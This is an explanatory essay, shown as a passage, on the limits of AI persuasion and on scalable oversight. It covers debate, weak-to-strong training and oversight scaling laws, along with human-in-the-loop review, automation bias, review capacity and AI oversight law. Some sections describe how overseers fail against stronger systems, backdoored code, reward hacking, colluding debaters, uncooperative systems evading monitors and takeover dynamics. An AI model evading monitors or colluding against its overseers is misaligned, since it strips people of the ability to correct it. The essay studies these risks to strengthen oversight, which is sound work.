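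A steerer who cares only about the final result can improve these odds by watching what happens and trying again. With three independent attempts at each step, a step with a 70% success rate works 97.3% of the time, and all ten steps work about 76% of the time. Dezfouli's adversaries steered this way in the first and third games. They responded to each choice and aimed for a total over the whole game, so a single failure had little effect on the result. In ordinary life, a failed attempt may put the person on guard or use up the only opportunity, as when someone turns down a job that can't be offered again.

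Planning a sequence of messages is also much harder than making one good offer. With four possible messages at each of ten steps, there are about a million (4¹⁰) possible sequences, without counting the different ways the person might respond. No one could test them all on one person, so the steerer would have to rely on simulated people, as Dezfouli and colleagues did, and those simulations would have to be accurate in situations that the steering created. Current digital twins are a poor basis for this because Park and colleagues' simulations exaggerated the effects of several psychology experiments about fivefold. None of the persuasion experiments tried to produce a sequence of decisions in someone's life.

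### Much stronger effects, or a ceiling

One reason to expect more persuasive systems is that developers have hardly tried to build them. The newer version of GPT-4o gained 3.5 points in under eight months, apparently as a side effect of changes to its general training. Training a leading model specifically to persuade, with detailed personal data and feedback from millions of conversations, might produce a much larger gain. The newest models in the debater experiments were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and developers have since released more capable ones.

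Repetition might also make the effects build up. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone by 12 points, and 40% of her accumulated shift survives until the next one. Her shift just after each conversation would approach

12 / (1 − 0.4) = 20 points

and would fall to eight before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which may be false if she has already heard the best arguments.

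There are also reasons to expect a limit to at least this kind of persuasion. The AI's six replies of 294 words each took about seven minutes to read at a typical speed of 240 words a minute, which was half of the conversation. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points. Tripling the number of claims again would require about 22 minutes of reading unless the claims were much shorter, and few people would read for that long. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who already leaned towards its position, partly because they had less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues add that some theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

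The trend so far doesn't settle whether AI models will become much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were reliably more persuasive among those they had trained in the same way, but they found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness among commercial models. The newer GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points in the 2025 experiments, and the mixture of older and newer models in the debater experiments moved them by about 13. The comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed, but it shows no sign of a sharp rise.

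A limit on how much people can read would slow a system that persuades them by supplying more facts. It would do less to restrain a system that controls what they see next, as Dezfouli's adversary did, or one they have talked to every day for years and come to trust. A system they talk to daily would not need to make its case in 14 minutes, and it could learn from each failure which arguments to avoid the next day.

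## Whether weaker overseers can check stronger systems, 2018 to 2026

People who cannot win an argument with an AI system may still have to decide whether its work is sound. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which weaker humans or AI systems supervise stronger ones. Its supporters hope that checking work is easier than doing it, and that an AI system people already trust can help them check the next one.

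A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. Those 27 checks work no matter who filled in the grid, so even a superintelligence couldn't pass off a wrong solution as right. A thirty-year plan for reforming pensions has no such list of checks. Its results will take decades to appear, people may disagree about what counts as success, and its author may know of a flaw that no reader would find.

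### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge about work too hard for her to check alone, and rewarding whichever one convinced her. Each system would have a reason to point out flaws in the other's answer, so the judge wouldn't have to find them herself. A novice at Go, for example, can't tell whether an expert's move is good, but she can count the score if two equally strong programs play on to the end.

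A debate can also reduce a large question to one small enough for the judge to check. Suppose a system claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million (there are 78,498). The judge can't count them, but she can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range and check that they add up to 80,000. At least one total must be wrong, and the opponent picks out a wrong one. The system then splits that half in two, and so on. After 20 rounds the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

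The opponent has a harder job because it has to know which total is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the original theory let the honest side do an exponentially large amount of calculation. They designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of calculation, even if its opponent does exponentially more.

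With human judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regarded this as a question for experiments. In their first experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing six pixels of the image to a third program, the judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues noted that nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin is never shown. The programs could show the judge pixels, but much of what would settle an argument about pensions hasn't happened yet.

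### A strong student with a weak teacher

Debate tries to improve the supervision. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how far a strong model could outgrow poor supervision. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A large model then learned from those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure has the same form as the one for predicting people's answers, with the small model (the teacher) as the baseline and the large model (the student) in place of the predictor:

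share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct answers. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. A stronger model can outperform its weaker teacher because it may already be able to do the task and need only learn which task people want done. But the stronger models did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what supervisors of AI systems need.

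The test may also have been too easy. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do these tasks, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work. A strong model may also imitate human mistakes more easily than it imitates a small model's mistakes.

More training on a weak teacher's labels can make the student worse. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a toy experiment in which the teacher was right 85% of the time. A student trained on 75 labelled examples did about as well as its teacher, and one trained on 2,000 did better. With 20,000, the student improved at first, then got worse as training continued. Someone with the correct answers could stop training at the right moment, but people won't have those answers when they supervise a system on work they can't do themselves.

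### Human and AI judges

Experiments with debate have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people, using claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, with three turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who instead talked to a single AI adviser that was assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

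This result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The debate group started below chance, so random guessing after the debate would have raised its score to 50%. With about 100 people in each of the five experiments, the final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly ten points. Combining judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised the final score to 65.3%. More confident judges were also more reliable, but the most confident group, who were right 75% of the time, made up only 28% of the sample.

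Judges also respond to things other than the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Changing one side's style of argument moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. They used only altered debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so an arbitrary change of style would probably matter less. But training a system to win debates would select for styles that sway judges.

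*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it was hard to help human judges check an AI that they knew was usually, but not always, right.

Weaker AI judges benefit from debate only under some conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

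Debate may be more useful in training than in a single decision. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge worked alone, its verdicts became less reliable as training continued, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable, and accuracy reached 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the judge working alone. The gain of two points is small, but lasting accuracy matters more when nobody has the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critiques to keep the contest balanced, and answers in mathematics are much easier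 to check than answers to policy questions such as how to reform pensions.

### Oversight as a contest

None of these experiments shows what happens as the gap between overseer and system grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. Up to 14 language models played each game in both roles, and each model received a separate Elo rating for each role.

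Engels and colleagues then related each rating to the model's general ability, g. In their model, skill at a game has two plateaus with a slope between them:

skill = lower plateau, if g is below g₁
skill = lower plateau + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
skill = upper plateau, if g is above g₂

Below g₁, a player is too weak for extra ability to help, like a toddler at chess. Above g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can, like an adult at tic-tac-toe. Between the two, skill rises with ability at rate α, so with α = 0.5, 100 more points of ability add 50 points of skill.

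People could supervise a much stronger system in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next, and so on. Smaller steps make each one safer. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found some evidence for this in training, where a weak model improved a strong one more when the two were closer in size. But smaller steps also mean more steps, and supervision fails if any of them fails.

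Let G be the total gap in general ability, n the number of links and h the overseer's head start, which is its advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. If one point of ability adds one point of skill on both sides, the chain succeeds with probability

[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − h)/400))]ⁿ

The table gives the results for a gap of 400 points.

| Links | Gap at each link | Each link, 400-point head start | Whole chain | Each link, no head start | Whole chain |
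|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 84.9% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 1.7% |

With a 400-point head start, two links do better than one because each overseer faces a much smaller gap. With four links, each link is safer still, but the chain as a whole is more likely to fail than with two. Without a head start, each link is more likely to fail than to succeed, so adding links only makes the chain more likely to fail.

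The head start matters far more than the number of links. With a head start of 1,200 points, a single link would succeed 99.0% of the time and two links 99.4%. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the opponent. Checking a sudoku is the extreme case, because no amount of ability helps the opponent.

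### Results for four games

Engels and colleagues used their fitted ratings to estimate how often the best chain would succeed in each of four games when the target was 400 points stronger than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
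| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI contained in a story told by another model | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate of 51.7% is much higher than the others, but it is barely better than having no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The slopes are more encouraging, since more capable models were better judges on most of the question sets but not more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, capability helped the opponent more than the overseer because more capable models produced working faults more often, though those faults were no harder to notice.

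All four figures are extrapolations. The weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart, so no overseer faced an opponent 400 points stronger. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data without a plateau. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and they were playing roles assigned by a prompt, so their behavior may be a poor guide to how a system with its own aims would act.

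The games had fixed rules, but people can give a real system less access or refuse to use work they can't check. A strong system might also find options that no game included.

A single score for general ability also leaves out a lot. The study took its score from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer, and a model can be popular there without being good at finding faults in code.

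Extra attempts can make up for lower ability. If one side makes ten attempts and an equally able side makes one, the best of the eleven has a 10/11 chance of coming from the first side, which is the expected score of a player with a 400-point Elo lead. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this as a reference, so that ten times as much computing power, spent on independent attempts, is worth exactly 400 Elo points. This helps an overseer only if its attempts are independent and it can recognise the best one. The chain calculation doesn't account for an overseer that runs more checks or uses better tools, although each overseer in Backdoor Code voted five times. Copies of one model tend to miss the same problems, and Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven.

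The calculation also assumes that the links are independent and the players are rivals. Two debaters who cooperated against the judge would defeat the purpose of the debate. If an overseer wrongly approved a system, that system would become the next overseer and the later links might be worthless, although people might discover the mistake and go back a step.

Even rare failures add up if people can't undo them. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if people had to oversee stronger systems repeatedly and any failure were permanent. With a 1% chance of failure each round, the chance of having avoided failure would fall to one half after about 69 rounds.

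### Keeping pace with the next generation

Oversight can also fail gradually and recover. The research group EleutherAI has built a dynamical model of governability, a set of equations for how human control changes as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. The model divides that work into a cooperative part, which helps people oversee and correct the next systems, and an uncooperative part, which makes this harder.

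A stripped-down version shows the mechanism. Let x be the uncooperative share of the work, k the share of cooperative work that accidentally produces uncooperative systems, and f the share of the resulting problems that people and their AI assistants find and fix. If both kinds of work otherwise reproduce equally well, then

next generation's x = (1 − f) × [x + k(1 − x)]

This example uses invented values of 5% for both x and k. If f is 20%, the uncooperative share rises to 7.8% in the next generation and eventually settles at about 17%. If f is 40%, it settles at 7%. If nobody fixes anything, it eventually reaches 100%, because accidents keep adding to it and nothing reduces it.

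In the full model, f changes too. Cooperative systems help people build better monitors, but larger and more automated projects are harder to monitor, and uncooperative systems try to avoid detection. Falling behind therefore makes it harder to catch up. Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. About three times as much monitoring, or fixing known problems six times as fast, would keep the share below 10%. Faster fixing alone could never get the share much below 8%, because people can fix only the problems they have noticed.

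These forecasts are very uncertain. EleutherAI treats all current misbehaviour as if it passed itself on to later systems, which it says isn't true today. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. Slightly more pessimistic assumptions than the central ones lead to a complete takeover. The model also assumes that human policy stays fixed, so people don't respond to bad news by slowing down or spending more on safety.

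Signs of a bad outcome would often be visible in time to act on them. Across EleutherAI's simulations, 35% ended well, compared with 60% of those where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's by the time AI contributed as much as people to building AI. But for every simulation that ended well, another ended badly even though its observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the first one's. A low observed rate can mean that systems behave well or that monitors miss a lot. People would see a rate of 2.5% if they caught half of the misbehaviour when the true rate was 5%, or a tenth of it when the true rate was 25%.

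EleutherAI suggests telling these cases apart by keeping old models and retesting them with each new generation of audits. If newer audits keep finding more misbehaviour in the same old model, the earlier ones were missing it. If the audits are still improving but stop finding more, people probably know that model's true rate of misbehaviour and can work out how much the original audit missed.

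## Keeping people in the loop, 1983 to 2026

Laws and company policies mostly rely on keeping a person involved in what the system does, which is simpler than having AI models debate each other. People call this keeping a human in the loop, a phrase that covers three different arrangements. Suppose the shopkeeper's pricing software can change thousands of prices a day. He can approve each change before it takes effect, watch the changes as they happen and step in when one looks wrong, or review them at the end of the month. All three take time, information, skill and authority, but in different forms.

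| Arrangement | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The system has to wait for him | What the action will do, and why | Judging a proposal | To refuse |
| Watching and intervening | He must notice, understand and act before the harm is irreversible | An up-to-date picture of the whole process | Recognising trouble and taking over | To stop the system or run it himself |
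| Reviewing afterwards | The harm must be repairable, or likely to recur | Complete and honest records | Working out what went wrong | To reverse decisions and change the system |

If one of these is missing, the others may be of little use. The shopkeeper, for example, could find wrong prices in his log, but only the software's vendor could correct them. Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations include a person only to meet a formal requirement, in a system that was not built to act on that person's judgement.

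Adding reviewers solves only part of the problem. If two reviewers each overlook 20% of faults through carelessness, and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But if neither understands the system well enough to recognise a certain kind of fault, both will miss it every time.

### The tasks that automation leaves

The classic account of these difficulties comes from factories and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers automate a process because they think its human operator is unreliable, but then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator's job is often to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

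The operator therefore takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual after a long period with little practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, but one who is out of practice tends to overshoot and then correct himself. He may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from his own corrections.

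The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

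If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, no person can check its decisions as they happen. A person monitoring the computer can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may not know what acceptable results look like.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Where people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should work at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if this is less efficient. These remedies cost money and give up some of the benefit of automating. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

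### Trusting a machine that is wrong

An overseer who still has the skill may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

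Suppose an AI system misreads 50 of 1,000 scans, and those 50 are no harder for people than the rest. Radiologists who judged every scan on their own with 80% accuracy would catch 40 of the mistakes. If seeing the system's wrong suggestions cut their accuracy on those scans to 30%, they would catch only 15. A test of their unaided skill would therefore greatly overstate how useful they are as a check on the system.

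Better AI may make people check its work less. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI system read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose system was deliberately imperfect. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes a similar problem in flight-simulator studies, where pilots made errors around 55% of the time in situations where they had the information to catch the automated system's mistake.

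Relying on a system that is usually right is reasonable. If it is right 99 times in 100, someone who checks every answer spends nearly all of that effort confirming correct ones. But an organisation that employs her to catch the one wrong answer needs her to check them all.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

Bainbridge suspected that the operators of her time were relying on skills they had learned before automation, which their successors wouldn't have. Colonoscopies now provide a partial test of this. Doctors use them to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

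Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. The confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

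The doctors may have grown used to having the tool point things out. But the study was observational, and the later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the drop remained after adjusting for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may simply have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

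A longer study, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and found no decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve when working without AI, and the others showed no significant change. This study wasn't randomised either, and it covered a single centre. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, mentions that the research team included developers of the AI system.

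So it is unclear whether the tool erodes doctors' skill, but much clearer that it helps while in use. In a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, reported in the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, adenoma detection rose by four percentage points at American veterans' facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at those that didn't. A hospital that always has the tool might therefore accept some loss of unaided skill, though the loss matters more if the hospital also relies on its doctors to catch what the tool misses.

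The World Economic Forum article, a 2026 opinion piece, generalises this. People stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work, and a more capable system takes over more of that work, so better AI could weaken oversight. The article calls this the oversight paradox and recommends that organisations ask whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI.

This is mostly Bainbridge's argument applied to office work. The change is faster now, since AI systems have gone from well below experts to well above them on some tests within about three years. But the recommended question is too strict for some work and too lenient for other work. Someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can still check the solution, and a lawyer who can draft a good contract without help may miss a flaw in one more sophisticated than any she could write.

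### Chess teams

Chess gives the longest record of what happens to a human partner as the machine improves. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

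In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and programs enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with a machine could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who worked less well with one.

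The human player helped the team because programs still had weaknesses that people could recognise, such as poor long-term planning. Programs then gained hundreds of Elo points and lost most of those weaknesses. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the main federation allows programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. A person may still help by choosing an opening or deciding what the computer should analyse, but this rarely wins a game. Tournament results aren't a controlled comparison, so they don't show exactly when people stopped adding much.

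A human partner improves a team's moves only if she is right more often than the program when she overrules it. Suppose she overrules it five times in a game, making two moves better and three worse. If the moves matter equally, the team would have done better without her, even if she is a grandmaster. As the program improves, fewer of its moves are worth overruling, and those become harder to identify.

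### When a person and an AI do better together

Experiments on other tasks show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an update that uses AI agents to find and analyse new experiments, and it covers 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

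| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (an effect size of 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (an effect size of -0.54). The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

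Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in an earlier study, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for all three.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if their errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

I calculated the last column, which shows what someone could achieve if she always knew whether to trust herself or the AI. People came close to this with birds, but with hotel reviews they did worse than if they had accepted every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. If so, people will be worst at choosing when to overrule an AI on the tasks where it is furthest ahead of them.

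The type of task also mattered. Combinations of humans and AI scored 0.27 below the better of the two working alone on decisions with fixed options, and 0.19 above it on open-ended work such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference to whether the combination beat the better of the two.

The case against combining people with AI is weaker than the averages suggest. *Confirmation bias* notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 figure of −0.35 comes from only 171 of the update's 1,955 measurements, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers behind the update checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also found better results where people and AI handled separate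 parts of a task, which suggests that having a person check every answer may be a poor use of human effort. But they didn't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

More importantly for control, these experiments measured average performance, and a reviewer may be worth having even if she lowers it. Suppose she wrongly overrules an AI on 20 of every 1,000 ordinary decisions, at a cost of £10 each, or £200 in total. If she also has a 1% chance of stopping a £100,000 disaster during those 1,000 decisions, that saves £1,000 on average, but an experiment that counted only correct answers would show her making the results worse.

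### How much people can review

Suppose a company runs 30,000 AI agents, each of which takes one consequential action a minute, and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. Then

reviewers at work = agents × actions per minute × minutes per review = 30,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 15,000

They would have to be at work at all times. A week has 168 hours, so with 40-hour weeks the company would need 63,000 employees, or about two for each agent, even before allowing for holidays and breaks. Few companies would pay for this, especially if their competitors didn't.

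The company could instead review a random sample, or only the actions that a filter marks as high-stakes. To compare the two methods, suppose one action in a million is seriously harmful, or about 43 a day, and the filter marks 1% of all actions, including 90% of the harmful ones.

| What people review | Reviewers at work | Harmful actions they see per day | How often each reviewer sees one |
|---|---|---|---|
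| Everything | 15,000 | 43 | Every 8,300 hours |
| A random 1% | 150 | 0.4 | Every 8,300 hours |
| The 1% marked as high-stakes | 150 | 39 | Every 93 hours |

A reviewer who checked everything would see a harmful action about once in four years of full-time work. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applied to watching a display, but it is hard to believe anyone would stay alert for four years. The filter is better on both counts, since people see most of the harmful actions and each reviewer sees one every two or three weeks.

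Sampling is good for finding faults that recur. If agents make the same mistake 300 times, a 1% sample has a 95% chance of including it at least once. The company can then correct the fault, provided that the earlier mistakes did no permanent damage. An agent also can't game a random sample if it doesn't know which actions people will check.

A filter can be gamed, and it is only as good as its criteria for danger. It might flag a transfer of £1 million but pass 10,000 transfers of £100. The company could combine the methods by reviewing everything flagged as high-stakes and a small random sample of the rest, which would also show how much the filter misses. If the filter were another AI system, people would have to trust that system too.

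A software company has already faced a mild version of this problem. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The total number of changes had risen 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

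The company coped mainly by having software review changes. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which people left written comments also fell, from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

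A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong. The obvious signs of trouble didn't increase. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviews worked well, or much of the human reviewing had never caught many serious faults.

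The damage also may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues note that their measures miss security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and they conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse. They studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI. But human review shrank there without anyone having to decide to take people out of the loop. Managers set a target for output, which led to more work than the reviewers could handle.

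### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. It covers high-risk systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit, education and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In proportion to the risk, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

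These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them. As the National Law Review reported that month, the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

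Article 14 covers information and the means to intervene, and another part of the Act requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require overseers to practise without the system. According to the World Economic Forum article, a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene but not that she will know when to. Europe's data protection law has a similar gap. It restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and regulators have said that token human involvement doesn't satisfy it. But a person's involvement is more than token only if she still knows enough to disagree.

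Human control of nuclear weapons has much weaker legal protection. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. This political statement was not a treaty and created no inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later, so in practice the commitment depends on what each government chooses to do.

The statement also covers only the final decision. A president might have ten minutes or less to respond to a warning of a missile attack. If AI systems had detected the attack, judged it to be real and ranked the possible responses, he would have complete authority but almost no time or independent information. His approval would satisfy the statement even though he might have no good way of telling whether the warning was false.

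### Blame and refusal

Critics argue that an overseer who can't really control a system mainly serves to take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had failed to do her job, which was to watch a machine that rarely required intervention, a task that Bainbridge had described as humanly impossible in 1983.

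A nominal overseer can also make things worse by reassuring everyone else. Managers who would not deploy an unreliable system on its own might accept it because a person signs off on every decision. If that person approves nearly everything, the managers have taken on the risks of full automation without deciding to.

Defenders of human oversight can accept all of this for fast, repetitive work and still want people to make decisions that are slow, irreversible or legally important. If a court takes weeks to decide whether to remove a child from her parents, a judge's time adds little to the delay. Such decisions are few enough for people to handle, even if people can't review everything an AI system does. The family can also question a judge, demand reasons and appeal. They are owed this as well as an accurate decision, so a more accurate program wouldn't settle who should decide.

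People can also bring knowledge that a system lacks. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. One case can't show how often people would do as well, and another officer might have passed the warning on. But a check by someone who reasons differently from the machine is most valuable when a mistake would be catastrophic, even if the check seldom changes the outcome.

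A person who has to carry out an order can also refuse it. This protection can work even when the machine is more capable than she is, but only if the system can't proceed without her and she won't lose her job for refusing. An organisation that wants faster decisions has reasons to remove both conditions.

Bainbridge thought operators could shut a plant down by hand if it could safely be left for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For faster failures, such as those that take seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant.

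## Limiting what is developed and deployed, 2023 to 2026

As a last resort, Bainbridge advised not building the plant. Since 2023, researchers, companies and politicians have argued about whether that advice applies to the most capable AI systems. Developers also have milder options. The table lists the main ones, from least to most restrictive.

| Measure | Main risk it reduces | What it leaves |
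|---|---|---|
| Withholding an ability from users | Customers misuse the ability | The model still has it |
| Limiting who has access | Most people can't misuse the model | Chosen users may leak or misuse it, and they gain an advantage over everyone else |
| Holding back a release | Outside use causes harm | The developer can still run the model |
| Pausing training | New abilities arrive before the safeguards for them | Existing models, and developers that don't pause |
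| Building systems that advise but don't act | A system pursues goals of its own | People may follow bad advice or misuse good advice |
| Prohibiting superintelligence | People lose control to a system they can't match | Misuse of weaker systems, and gradual disempowerment |

### Withheld abilities and delayed releases

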